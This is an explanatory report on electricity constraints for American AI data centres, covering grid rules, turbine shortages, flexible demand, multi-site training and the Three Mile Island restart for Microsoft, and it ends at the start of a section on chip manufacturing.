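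### Federal rules for large users

In June 2026 FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to justify or change their rules for large users within 60 days. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large user as a new commercial or industrial customer that connects to the high-voltage network and has a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site. FERC wants clear procedures for applications and studies, protection for other customers from paying a large user's costs, and new kinds of service for users willing to reduce their demand when the grid is strained. PJM had to report separately on how it would find enough generation for everyone.

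Changing the rules is slow because federal and state governments share authority over electricity. PJM had planned to limit large users' supply when necessary if they didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, which had wanted it to go further and establish PJM's authority to turn large users away, according to RTO Insider. PJM therefore has little power to slow demand, and faster studies alone won't add power plants.

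Data centres have also caused a new kind of reliability problem. On 22 July 2026, a routine disturbance on a transmission line led data centres with a combined demand of nearly 3.9 gigawatts to switch to their own backup generators. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, so losing that much demand at once disturbs the voltage and frequency, much as losing several large power plants would. PJM kept the system safe, but the event was the largest of its kind it had seen. It has since proposed that data centres must stay connected through such disturbances, which would add another technical requirement for developers.

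### Is demand growing ten times faster than the grid?

*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that the power going to American data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2% a year. Data centres took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth adds demand equal to about 1% of the grid, half as much as the grid adds by growing 2%. If both rates continued, from about 2030 data centres would add more demand each year than the grid adds capacity.

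The 19% figure needs some caution, because it would mean a 77-fold increase over 25 years. It is also higher than the growth of about 13% a year that Berkeley Lab's estimates of electricity use imply for 2014 to 2023. Howden also estimates that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, or 110 gigawatts, from outside the grid in 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at 5%, though it considers 110 gigawatts off the grid unlikely. The estimate implies a total of about 190 gigawatts, compared with about 148 gigawatts in Smith and colleagues' central forecast if data centres use half their capacity on average.

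Howden's comparison does show how different the two industries are. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, says that utilities "got out of practice" at building during about 25 years when demand grew little. He attributes about half of the current growth in demand to uses other than data centres, such as electric vehicles and electric heating.

### Delays and local opposition

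The best count of late projects comes from the data firm Sightline Climate. In February 2026 it found no signs of construction on up to 11 gigawatts of the data centre capacity announced to open worldwide that year. Construction typically takes at least 12 months, so most of that capacity could not open on schedule. Sightline concluded that up to half of the year's projects might be late. Its report was a forecast and gives little information about cancellations. In September, Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh similarly estimated that 50 to 60% of projects in the United States would take longer than the one or two years developers hope for.

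Many proposed data centres may never have been realistic. According to Business Report, proposed American data centres that are still looking for power total roughly 600 gigawatts, compared with 183 gigawatts for those that have signed agreements with utilities. Even the signed projects exceed the 148 gigawatts implied by Smith and colleagues' forecast for 2030. A project is much more likely to be finished once construction has begun, because the developer has usually secured equipment, workers and money by then.

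Local opposition now delays projects as well. A data centre needs land-use approval, and its power lines may need permits in places that gain nothing from it. Residents can challenge either, and they can demand a vote. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These results probably overstate opposition elsewhere, because such measures mostly reach the ballot where a dispute already exists. But national surveys also found majority opposition. In the summer of 2026, 61% of adults surveyed by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center opposed new data centres in their area, as did 70% of those under 30. Gallup found 71% opposed to a local AI data centre.

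Opposition can stop projects across a whole state. Latitude Media reports that New York's governor has enacted the country's first statewide moratorium on data centre projects, giving regulators up to a year to write rules protecting the grid, the environment and people's electricity bills. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, finds that opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment threaten even projects backed by large technology companies. A developer can move to a town with less opposition, but it then has to start again with a new grid study.

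### Who pays

A data centre can raise other people's bills even if it pays its own in full. Every buyer in a capacity auction pays the same price, so extra demand raises the price for all of them. According to PJM's market monitor, data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the cost of the July auction and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Customers with existing fixed-price contracts or their own power plants avoid some of this increase.

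New lines and substations also add to bills, because utilities spread much of their cost over all customers. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four American grids in a paper published in *Nature Energy*. They found that in 2025 data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth, or $3.12 billion of $8.25 billion. They also estimated that data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up 30 to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% increase would raise the bill by 6 to 10% if the utility passed all of it on. Lower-income and rural households bear the heaviest burden, according to the study.

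Defenders of the industry put more of the blame on the market's rules. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, argue that PJM's auction design and its model of the grid are the main reason bills in the region have risen by about 20%. They estimate that errors in the model will have cost customers $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data and forecasts to the industry, so it isn't neutral. But PJM changed how it credits power plants in 2025/26, the year the price rose ninefold, so growing demand can't explain the whole increase. Both explanations can be true, since badly designed rules can make the same extra demand more expensive.

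Another argument in the industry's favour is that a large customer can eventually lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid for decades. That works only if the customer stays and pays enough. Burke says that utilities now ask developers for more money in advance, so that the utilities aren't left paying for unused equipment. According to the law firm White & Case, FERC wants large users to sign agreements to pay a minimum amount towards transmission costs. AI companies could easily afford to pay more. The $5.1 billion that other customers paid in the Cornell study is less than 1% of the $700 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could spend in 2026.

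## Ways of powering AI without waiting for the grid

Developers who can't wait years for a full grid connection can generate electricity at the data centre (on-site generation). They can also ask for a faster connection in return for using less power at peak hours, or divide a training run among several smaller sites that are easier to supply. Most of these options cost more than ordinary grid power, so their use depends on how much developers will pay for speed.

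### Gas turbines

Natural gas is the usual fuel for on-site generation because gas plants are fairly cheap and quick to build. In a gas turbine, burning fuel produces hot gas that spins a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same gas. According to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), large combined-cycle plants take 36 to 48 months from order to operation, while small turbines without the steam stage take 18 to 24. Many small turbines are modified jet engines, and in a handful of American examples they cost over 50% more.

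The faster plant can easily be worth the extra money to an AI company. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $900 million for a gigawatt, so a 50% premium would add $450 million. The H100 chips that a gigawatt can power would rent for about $860 million a month at $2 an hour each. Starting a year earlier should earn back more than the premium, even after the developer pays for the chips and the extra fuel.

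But buyers now have to wait for turbines too. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. In the second quarter of 2026, the company shipped 3 gigawatts of turbines and signed orders and reservations for 20 gigawatts (Jaffe, 2026). Its backlog had grown to 122 gigawatts by the end of September, and it expects at least 130 by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026).

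| Manufacturer | Backlog in mid-2026 | Planned output per year | Years to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | 20 GW in 2026 | 5.8 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 22 GW until 2027 | 3.1 |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW, large turbines only | no figure in gigawatts | unknown |

GE Vernova would need nearly ten years to clear its backlog if it kept shipping 3 gigawatts a quarter, although one quarter is a poor guide to a whole year. GE Vernova plans to increase its output to 24 gigawatts a year by 2028 and Siemens to more than 30, while Mitsubishi plans to double its output over two years.

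The gas turbine shortage is already raising prices. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Russian trade report *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026). Only about a fifth of the company's hundred or so gas customers are data centre operators, so AI companies are competing with utilities around the world. High demand has also helped other suppliers, with ServerNews reporting that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US gas turbine orders.

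### Rented turbines, engines and fuel cells

A developer who can't get a new turbine can look for a rented or used one. xAI rented gas generation before its site had a grid connection, installed turbines before it had permits, and had a gas plant taken apart overseas and imported. Its Memphis data centre has since used grid power when demand is low and its own generators at peak times. Building this way carries legal risks. SpaceXAI, which now runs xAI's business, faces a possible $6.1 million fine over a data centre in Mississippi and new litigation over gas turbines, according to ServerNews.

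Gas engines, which burn fuel in cylinders like a car engine, are another option. Most produce less than 20 megawatts, so a large site needs dozens of them. That means more maintenance, but the site can open with only a few engines running, and it loses little power when one fails.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they cause less local air pollution. Bloom Energy, an American manufacturer, said in July 2025 that it could supply an entire Oracle data centre within 90 days. At the time its factories could make about one gigawatt of fuel cells a year, and it planned to double that by the end of 2026. Even then, its output would be a tenth of what GE Vernova plans for turbines. The cells also wear out and need replacing every few years.

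All of this equipment needs a steady supply of gas, and installations beyond a certain size need a large new pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* noted that no planned AI data centre known to its researchers had more than one gigawatt of off-grid generation. Most developers treat off-grid generation as a temporary measure until they can connect to the grid.

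### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels are easier to buy than turbines. American factories could make 55 gigawatts of them a year by mid-2025, while the country installed about 40 gigawatts in 2024. Delays come from permits, installation and especially the grid connection, which can take five to seven years for a conventional solar project. A report cited by Epoch AI proposed avoiding the grid by building solar farms of 100 megawatts to 1 gigawatt for individual data centres, with batteries and some gas generation as backup. It estimated that such a site could open in about two years, and that the American Southwest had room for more than 1,000 gigawatts.

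The main difficulty with solar power is that a data centre runs day and night. To allow for darkness and bad weather, Epoch AI assumed that five gigawatts of panels would support one gigawatt of data centre demand. Each gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometres, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 150 square kilometres, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. Running through a 14-hour winter night on batteries alone would take 14 gigawatt-hours of storage, plus a reserve for cloudy days. Gas backup reduces the number of batteries needed, but the developer then has to find generators and fuel. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans to run a gigawatt-scale data centre mainly on solar power.

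### Using less at peak hours

A data centre can also fit on the existing grid by using less power when other demand is high. The hypothetical region with 10 gigawatts of power plants and a 9.5-gigawatt peak would run short if a one-gigawatt data centre opened there. But if the operator agreed to halve the data centre's demand whenever other customers used more than 9 gigawatts, total demand would never exceed 10. Leaving aside the reserves that a real grid needs, the region could then connect the data centre without building anything. Other customers rarely use more than 9 gigawatts, so the data centre would rarely have to cut back.

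*Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimated that 22 American grid regions could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum annual consumption, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1%. Together, these regions use 95% of the country's electricity, Utility Dive reported. The lower figure is about three quarters of the capacity of all American nuclear plants.

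The sacrifice is small. Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is the same as switching off for 22 hours. In practice the reductions would be partial and would be spread over about 85 hours:

0.0025 × 8,760 hours ≈ 22 hours at full power

22 ÷ 85 ≈ 26% average reduction

Losing 22 hours of rental a year on a gigawatt of H100s costs about $26 million. A gigawatt of capacity in PJM's latest auction costs more than four times as much.

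The software company Emerald AI used 256 Nvidia chips at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, to test whether a working data centre could make cuts of this size. The local utilities asked for a 25% reduction lasting three hours at times of peak demand, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp up. They also wanted no surge afterwards, which could happen if postponed jobs all restarted together. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports that the team ran 33 experiments in all, with 212 computing jobs, and that the software met the utilities' targets in both utility tests.

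A later trial on a 130-kilowatt cluster also tested rapid cuts in power use and adjustments in response to the carbon emissions of the grid's supply. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), by researchers at Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid, Nvidia and Oracle, reports that high-priority jobs kept their promised level of service. The results are encouraging, but several of these organisations would profit from wider use of the method, and a gigawatt data centre is more than 7,000 times the size of the cluster.

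Large training runs may be harder to slow down, but they don't have to be continuous. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares training to an always-on industrial process in which thousands of chips work in step, often for weeks. However, operators already save their progress and restart after chip failures, as Meta did many times with Llama 3.1 405B. Inference is different because users expect an answer immediately, so the operator would have to send their requests to another site or switch to batteries and generators.

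The Duke estimate probably shows what is possible under good conditions. Reducing demand at the regional peak doesn't help if the line to the data centre is too small at other hours. Epoch AI also cautions that nobody has tried flexible demand at anything close to 100 gigawatts. Grid operators have to be certain that data centres will reduce their demand, so the Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke centre that published the study, defines flexibility as a binding commitment that a utility or grid operator can enforce. Google has made agreements to reduce demand in Indiana and Tennessee.

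### Rules about bringing power

Some governments and grid operators don't want to leave these choices to developers. In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which requires users of at least 75 megawatts that connect after 2025 to be able to reduce their demand in an emergency. The grid operator can also tell them to switch to their backup generators. The law doesn't require developers to build power plants.

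PJM's plan to limit supply to large users who brought no new generation came closer to such a requirement, but FERC rejected most of it, which leaves more of the decision to the states. A strict requirement would protect other customers from shortages and higher capacity prices. But it would also send every developer to the same few turbine manufacturers, and a data centre that could have opened by cutting part of its power use for 85 hours a year might have to wait until 2031 for a turbine.

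### Training one model at several sites

Ten sites of 500 megawatts are easier to find than one of 5 gigawatts. To use them for a single training run, a developer can use data parallelism, which means putting a full copy of the model at each site and dividing the training data among the sites. At every step, each site processes its part of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, which is a list of small adjustments, one for each parameter. The sites then combine their gradients and update all the copies in the same way. Because the sites mainly exchange gradients, the traffic between them depends on the size of the model.

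In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how much power such a network could use in 2030. It expected American data centres to have 90 gigawatts of capacity by then, of which other computing would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. It assumed that the largest company would control a third of this and could devote 80% of its share to one run:

30 GW × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 GW

Uncertainty about each of these numbers widened the estimate to between 2 and 45 gigawatts, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI also expected links of 4 to 20 petabits (million billion bits) per second between data centres, fast enough for even larger runs, so it concluded that power would be the tighter limit on training. The central estimate now looks low, because the same shares would give 26 gigawatts if American AI capacity reaches 100 gigawatts in 2030, as Epoch AI has since projected.

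In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out a specific design with 23 data centres from Illinois to Georgia, next to gas plants with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 53 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, in about 100 days. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange would take:

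72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

Light also takes 0.024 seconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, bringing the total to about 0.22 seconds. The chips would spend 4.8 seconds on each batch, so the run would take less than 5% longer even if they sat idle during every exchange. A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but the entire network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

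The power supply is a weaker part of this design than the network. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only at peak times. Other customers need its power in those hours, so the data centre beside it would have to use less then. Epoch AI acknowledges that these particular plants probably wouldn't be available.

Companies have already used parts of the method. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's hypothetical model would have about 200 times as many parameters. Microsoft is planning a network that would let its data centres in different regions train a model together. Some newer kinds of work, such as generating synthetic training data or having a model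 practise tasks, are easier to divide because the sites don't have to exchange gradients every few seconds.

Developers still have good reasons to prefer one large campus to several linked sites. Linking sites adds engineering work and points of failure, and each site needs its own permits, workers and materials. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest sites they can and to link distant ones mainly for training runs that need more than 10 gigawatts.

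### Will AI companies simply pay more?

In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that electricity was unlikely to slow American AI much. It estimated that chips cost about ten times as much as power in the leading data centres, so a company willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on chips will also pay for expensive turbines, batteries or fuel. Epoch AI expected power shortages to delay construction by months, not years.

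The rental price of an H100 gives a similar picture. At 1.7 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour:

1.7 kW × $0.08 ≈ $0.14 an hour

$0.14 ÷ $2.00 ≈ 7%

Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add about 7% to the cost of using the chip, and tripling it would add about 14%. Electricity's share of the cost may grow, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that by 2030 a dollar would buy eight times as much computing power, and each calculation would need a quarter of the energy. A dollar's worth of chips would then use twice as much electricity, so doubling the price of electricity would add about 14% to the cost, which is still affordable.

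Money can't shorten every wait for power. A rich buyer can get a turbine sooner by paying for another customer's place in line, but the factory doesn't make an extra one that year, so someone else has to wait. Developers also can't pay to skip a grid study, a permit hearing or a local vote. In 2024, Epoch AI warned that transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete and that large investments might not speed up grid expansion by much.

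Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Developers have kept building very large sites. In April, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's Stargate project had six American sites under construction besides the one operating in Texas, and projected that Stargate would pass 9 gigawatts by 2029. But only 0.3 gigawatts were operating, and many of the other data centres due to open in 2026 may be late. PJM's high capacity prices have also attracted little new supply.

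The turbine market has changed most since Epoch AI made its argument. In December 2025, Epoch calculated that GE Vernova and Siemens would make more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030. At that time, GE Vernova's backlog reached into 2028. By summer 2026, the two companies had 185 gigawatts on order or reserved, and GE Vernova was offering delivery in 2031. AI companies can still get some of those turbines by outbidding other customers, but they can no longer count on much unsold production before 2030.

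American AI data centres had about 15 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, so reaching 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would mean adding 17 a year. GE Vernova earns about 40% of its revenue in the United States and Siemens about 20%. If the same shares apply to the 42 gigawatts of turbines they plan to make each year, about 12 would go to American customers. Grid planners count on about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak times, so those turbines would provide roughly 10 gigawatts a year for all uses, including homes and factories.

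Epoch AI's estimate of a delay of months is therefore plausible for a wealthy company building one site, but too optimistic for the whole industry if developers rely mainly on new gas plants. Flexible demand could make up the shortfall without new turbines, but utilities would have to accept it for tens of gigawatts, and published trials have so far covered only a few hundred kilowatts.

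## Restarting the Three Mile Island reactor for Microsoft

Nuclear plants run day and night and emit no carbon dioxide, which suits AI companies that want steady power and have promised to cut their emissions. A new reactor takes many years to build, but a few closed ones are intact enough to reopen. The best-known is Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, about 10 miles south of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Its owner, Constellation Energy, plans to restart it in 2027 under a 20-year contract with Microsoft.

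### Why the reactor closed and why it is worth reopening

Three Mile Island had two reactors. Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979 and never ran again, and EnergySolutions is now dismantling it. The accident did not damage Unit 1, an independent plant that began commercial operation in 1974. Constellation closed Unit 1 on 20 September 2019, with more than 14 years left on its licence. It had run at full capacity 96.3% of the time in its last year, but its electricity was too expensive.

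Exactly five years after the closure, Constellation announced the largest power purchase agreement in its history. Microsoft will buy the reactor's output of about 835 megawatts for 20 years. Constellation renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center, after Chris Crane, who had led its former parent company and died earlier that year.

Reliable power had become much more valuable by then. If PJM credited all 835 megawatts, the reactor would have earned about $9 million a year from capacity auctions at the 2024/25 price, and would earn $99 million a year at the price from the July 2026 auction. Technology companies also pay a premium for large amounts of carbon-free power, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026).

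Constellation expects the restart to cost about $1.6 billion, or $1,900 per kilowatt, which is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for a new gas plant. But the reactor could power H100 chips that would rent for $8.6 billion a year, several times the cost of the restart. The Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion for the project in 2025.

A 20-year contract protects Constellation against the risk Lovins describes of building for demand that never arrives. That risk seemed real in February 2025, when analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases on a couple of hundred megawatts of data centre space. Microsoft replied that it still planned to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure that fiscal year.

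Constellation has warned investors of "significant penalties" if it misses the contract's deadlines, according to POWER Magazine's *Constellation Races to Revive Crane Nuclear Plant Amid Tight Timelines, Market Shifts*. The reactor's old licence would cover only about the first seven years of the contract, so Constellation plans to apply for an extension to 2054.

### Repairs, equipment and staff

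Constellation had shut the plant down but barely begun to dismantle it. Workers had drained and switched off most of the major systems but removed no major components, according to *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis* by Dennis Moore, the project's licensing lead. They had also moved all the used fuel into sealed storage containers called dry casks and drained the pool that once held it.

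The steam generators, which use the reactor's heat to boil water for the turbine, were critical because replacing them is a major project. Constellation had installed new ones in 2009. In spring 2024, before announcing the restart, it had every tube in them tested with electric currents, which reveal cracks and thinning. The inspectors found nothing abnormal.

Constellation had to replace the plant's main power transformers, which are of the scarce step-up type. It ordered three for $35 million, for delivery in 2026. That is only about 2% of the project's cost, but the plant can't deliver power without them. Constellation also had to inspect the generator, turbines and condensers, and test each safety system before relying on it again.

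The plant employed more than 600 full-time workers before it closed. By February 2025 Constellation had hired more than 200 and planned to pass 600 before the restart. Reactor operators train on a simulator, a working copy of the control room. Crane's simulator had been without power since 2019, and Constellation had to restore it, have regulators inspect it and get the training programmes accredited again. The company told investors that a shortage of qualified workers could delay the restart or raise its cost.

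### Permission to run again

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. After the closure, Constellation certified to the NRC that it had permanently stopped running Unit 1 and had removed the fuel. The company kept its licence, but the licence no longer allowed it to run the reactor or put fuel in it.

No regulation sets out how to reverse those certifications. In 2021 the NRC rejected a petition to write one, but noted that no law prohibited a reversal. Constellation therefore asked in November 2024 for an exemption that would let it withdraw the certifications. In 2025 it also requested three licence amendments, which would restore the emergency plan, the security plan and the rules for operating the reactor. The NRC is considering all four requests together.

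In September 2026, the NRC and the Department of Energy's loan office completed their environmental review and found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation therefore did not need a full environmental impact statement, which would have taken much longer.

In February 2027 federal officials will grade the plant's staff and local emergency services on their response to a simulated accident. Moore's presentation lists this exercise as a condition of final approval. Constellation must then report that the plant is ready. Once the NRC has approved the requests, the company can withdraw its certifications and load fuel. NRC officials said in July 2026 that the plant was on track to produce power by the middle of 2027. Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive,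 expects the restart in the second half of that year, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). The later date seems more realistic, since the exercise is only a few months before midsummer.

### Is the restart safe?

Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. He points out that most American plants date from 1970 to 1990, and their designers planned for the natural disasters of that era. Climate change is now making extreme weather more frequent and severe. Lyman thinks owners could restore closed plants if they set the right level of safety and paid to reach it, but he told the Associated Press that this isn't happening. He wants the public money behind the restarts to go towards reducing these risks.

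Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, compares a restart to getting a car back on the road after a few years in storage. The driver needs a valid licence and every part has to work. A nuclear plant is far more complicated, but Allen considers restarting one relatively straightforward.

Allen describes how to return a plant to its earlier standard, while Lyman doubts that standard is good enough. Moore supports Lyman's description to some extent, because the new emergency and security plans mainly restore the versions the NRC approved before the plant closed. But Crane must also meet a requirement newer than its design. Since the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, American plants have had to keep portable pumps and generators ready to cool the fuel if an extreme event cuts off normal power. This addresses part of Lyman's concern but doesn't strengthen the original buildings.

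Some people who live near the plant are afraid of another accident. At a public meeting in July 2026, NRC officials tried to reassure residents, some of whom remembered the partial meltdown, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026). The Federal Emergency Management Agency is reviewing the emergency plans of the five counties partly within 10 miles of the reactor, and these counties will take part in the February exercise. Constellation has cited a poll in which Pennsylvanians favoured the restart by more than two to one, but the poll covered the whole state, and most Pennsylvanians would not have to evacuate after an accident.

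### Connection rights from another plant

Unit 1 had supplied the grid for 45 years, but Constellation still had to apply to PJM to reconnect it. PJM agreed to an early connection, and Constellation moved its target from 2028 to 2027. Then, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks regulator's help for 2027 plant restart*, PJM found that some of the transmission upgrades needed to carry the plant's full output would take until 2031, four years after the target restart date.

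Constellation found a way around this at Eddystone, its plant near Philadelphia. Two units there, which burn gas or oil, held 760 megawatts of capacity interconnection rights. A plant needs these rights to sell capacity in PJM's auctions. Constellation had planned to close both units in 2025, but the US energy secretary ordered them to stay open to keep the grid reliable.

In March 2026 Constellation asked FERC for permission to transfer the Eddystone units' capacity rights to Crane, and FERC agreed on 1 June. The Eddystone units can still generate electricity, but they can no longer sell capacity. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) quotes FERC's finding that the transfer could "enable Crane to be fully operational before December 31, 2030".

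The transferred rights cover 91% of Crane's output. Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026) explains that a refusal would not have stopped the restart but could have limited how much power the plant delivered. The transfer means Crane largely takes over Eddystone's place in the capacity market, so the reserve PJM can count on grows by much less than 835 megawatts. The region still gains compared with the original plan, which would have closed both Eddystone units.

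Few other projects could copy this solution. Constellation happened to own an old plant in the same network with almost exactly the rights it needed. A developer without such a plant would have had to wait for the upgrades or start with reduced output.

### What Microsoft gets

Crane will feed PJM's grid, with no direct line to a Microsoft data centre. Its electricity will mix with that of every other plant on the grid, and Microsoft's data centres will draw from that shared supply. Microsoft is buying energy, capacity and the right to count the power as carbon-free. It uses such purchases to match the electricity its data centres in PJM consume. When the reactor stops for refuelling, about every two years, the data centres will run on power from other plants.

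Three Mile Island will therefore power Microsoft's AI only in a loose sense. Microsoft's data centres also run email, file storage and business software, and the contract doesn't reserve the power for AI. The contract also doesn't give new data centres a grid connection, so Microsoft still has to wait for the local utility's studies and upgrades wherever it builds.

The contract increases the total supply of power because it pays for a reactor that would otherwise have stayed shut. Many nuclear contracts instead buy power from plants that already run. In the second quarter of 2026, Constellation signed agreements with other customers for about 920 megawatts, of which roughly 890 will come from existing plants. Dominguez defends such deals by arguing that data centres would face long delays if each had to wait for a new power plant. That is a fair point about speed, but in a region already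 short of capacity, someone else then has to find replacement power. Crane's added capacity would equal about 12% of PJM's shortfall in the July auction if PJM credits all of it.

At 1.7 kilowatts per H100, the reactor's output would run about half a million chips:

835,000 kW ÷ 1.7 kW ≈ 490,000 chips

The reactor's output would be enormous for a single data centre, but it is less than 3% of the world's 30 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity at the end of 2025. It would supply between 5% and 21% of the 4 to 16 gigawatts forecast for the largest training run of 2030.

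Crane should produce about 7 terawatt-hours a year if it runs as reliably as it did before closing. That is 30% of the 23.6 terawatt-hours Microsoft used in its 2023 fiscal year. The share will be smaller by the time the reactor restarts, because Microsoft has added many data centres since then.

### Palisades, Duane Arnold and reactor upgrades

Owners are trying to restart two other American reactors. Together with Crane, they would supply 2.25 gigawatts, and the Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion for the three. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, so the owners have no finished project to base a schedule on.

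| Reactor | Owner | Years of operation | Output | Federal loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Pennsylvania | Constellation | 1974 to 2019 | 835 MW | $1 billion |
| Palisades, Michigan | Holtec | 1971 to 2022 | about 800 MW | $1.5 billion |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | NextEra | 1975 to 2020 | about 615 MW | up to about $1.9 billion |

Palisades is the furthest along. Holtec bought the plant to dismantle it and had started the work, but had done nothing irreversible when Michigan officials encouraged it to restart the plant instead and offered state funding. In August 2026 Holtec began loading fuel, one of the last major steps before a restart, but paused after a fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) tilted. Crane can't load fuel until after the February exercise, and a similar problem then would leave little time to restart by midsummer.

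Duane Arnold was due to close in October 2020 because replacing it with wind and other cheaper sources was projected to save customers $300 million. A windstorm damaged the plant that August, and its owner, NextEra, did not restart it. To bring it back, NextEra has to deal with the storm damage as well as the effects of several idle years. Its chief executive, John Ketchum, has said the company felt "really good" about its ability to do so.

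Owners can also get more electricity from reactors that are already running. In an uprate, engineers install more efficient turbines or modify the plant so that the reactor can safely produce more heat. Google signed a 20-year agreement in October 2026 for uprates that will add 890 megawatts at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to Constellation's *Powering America's Clean and Reliable Energy Future*. That is slightly more than Crane's output. A week earlier, Amazon had agreed to a similar deal for 190 megawatts at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland.

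Uprates appear to cost more per kilowatt than restarting Crane. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the Google deal at $4.3 billion. If that is what the work costs, the uprates cost about $4,800 per kilowatt, two and a half times as much as the restart. *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan* (Patel, 2026) reports that in late October the Department of Energy offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for 1.1 gigawatts of uprates at eight plants. The Google and Amazon deals together come to almost exactly 1.1 gigawatts, so the loan probably supports much of the same work and shouldn't be counted as additional supply.

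### How many reactors are left

American companies closed 13 reactors between 2013 and 2022. The ten other than Crane, Palisades and Duane Arnold are much poorer candidates for a restart. Restarts are quick and fairly cheap only when the expensive parts are still in place, as they were at Crane. At most of the ten, contractors have already cut up the reactor or the equipment inside it, so reopening them would be closer to building a new plant.

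If American AI data centres add the 17 gigawatts a year needed to reach 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030, Crane's output will cover less than three weeks of that growth. All three restarts and the 1.1 gigawatts of uprates would together cover about ten weeks. Even if owners could reopen the other ten reactors, these would add only about 8 gigawatts, or less than six months' growth.

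## How AI chips are made and where production is limited

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, will produce as much computing power in 2026 as 23 million H100s, while Three Mile Island's reactor could power only about half a million H100s. AI companies say they would buy more chips if they could. Making the chips takes many specialised steps, and one to three companies control each of the hardest ones, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

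### From a design to a working rack

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device, which usually contains several dies. In an AI chip, one or more logic dies do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them.

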